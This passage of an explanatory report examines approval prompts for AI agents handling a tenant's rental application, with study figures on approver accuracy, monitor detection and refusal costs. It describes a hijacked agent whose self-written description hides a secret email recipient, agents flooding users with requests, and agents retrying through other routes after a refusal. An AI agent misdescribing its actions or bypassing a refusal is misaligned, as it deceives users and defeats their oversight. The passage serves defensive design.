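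| The same facts, with a statement of the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

In the last version, the prompt stated that the attachment contained material from the raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. Showing more information produced most of the improvement, and the benefit of the added statement is uncertain. After adjustment, the statement was associated with a fall in unsafe approvals of 7.9 percentage points, but the 95 per cent interval runs from a fall of 19.7 points to a rise of 3.8. When the problem depended on a chain of earlier steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each of the last two versions.

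The statement also has to be accurate. In a separate test, the monitor that supplies it detected 89.2 per cent of 120 violations, so the user would not have been told about roughly one in nine.

At 33 seconds each, forty informative prompts a week would take the tenant 22 minutes, twice as long as with the short descriptions. A tenant might spend that long on each of five requests but probably not on each of forty, so an intermediary can use informative prompts only if it asks rarely.

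It also matters who writes the approval prompt. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) compared prompts in the agent's own words with prompts that trusted software generates from the actual request. In one example, a hijacked agent emails a report to the user's boss and adds a hidden copy to an outsider. All 15 language models acting as approvers approved the email when they saw the agent's description, which left out the hidden copy, and refused it when the trusted version listed both recipients.

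Across the tests with these models, trusted text raised the share of attacks they caught from 30 to 98 per cent, though they also refused some harmless requests. With simulated human approvers who compared the prompt with the task, the success rate of misleading descriptions fell from 54 to 3 per cent. No people took part, and a simulated approver that always compares the two is more careful than most users. The results show that trusted text makes a deception visible, but they do not measure how often a person would notice it.

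Trusted text doesn't stop an agent from flooding the user with requests, and flooding still often worked in these tests. Kodathala and colleagues therefore recommend limiting how many requests can wait at once, merging duplicates, and locking out an agent after repeated refusals.

For the income check, the tenant's phone could display: "Tell this letting agency, once, whether you earn at least 3,600 euros a month. It will not see your transactions." The phone would generate this message from the request the tenant is about to sign, and show any explanation from the agent separately, marked as unverified. If the agency later asked for the exact income, the phone would display a new request that looked clearly different.

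### What refusals cost

Every stricter setting also blocks some legitimate work. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, approval of harmless requests was about six percentage points lower with the most informative prompt than with the simplest, although the samples are too small to measure the difference precisely. A delay can harm the tenant as much as a refusal. If a request expires after 30 minutes while the tenant is at work, the agency may offer the flat to someone else.

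The intermediary can reduce this problem without approving anything by default. It can ask for the tenant's permission at the start of the application instead of close to the agency's deadline. It can also report a request waiting for the tenant as "pending", so the agency doesn't mistake it for a failed check. If the request expires, the tenant should be able to restart it without repeating the whole application.

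Agents may also respond to a refusal by retrying or looking for another route. This is useful if the new route is safer, but dangerous if it bypasses the intermediary. Salerno and colleagues recommend letting users reject a whole approach as well as a single action. For example, if the tenant rejects emailing a bank statement to the agency, the refusal should also cover uploading it to the agency's website.

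Claude Code asks the user for manual approval after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in one session. This keeps the work moving, but it passes the most doubtful requests to the user, who is the weaker reviewer by Anthropic's figures. An intermediary handling bank records would be safer if it stopped the agent after a few refusals and handed the task to the tenant, who can send the agency a payslip directly.
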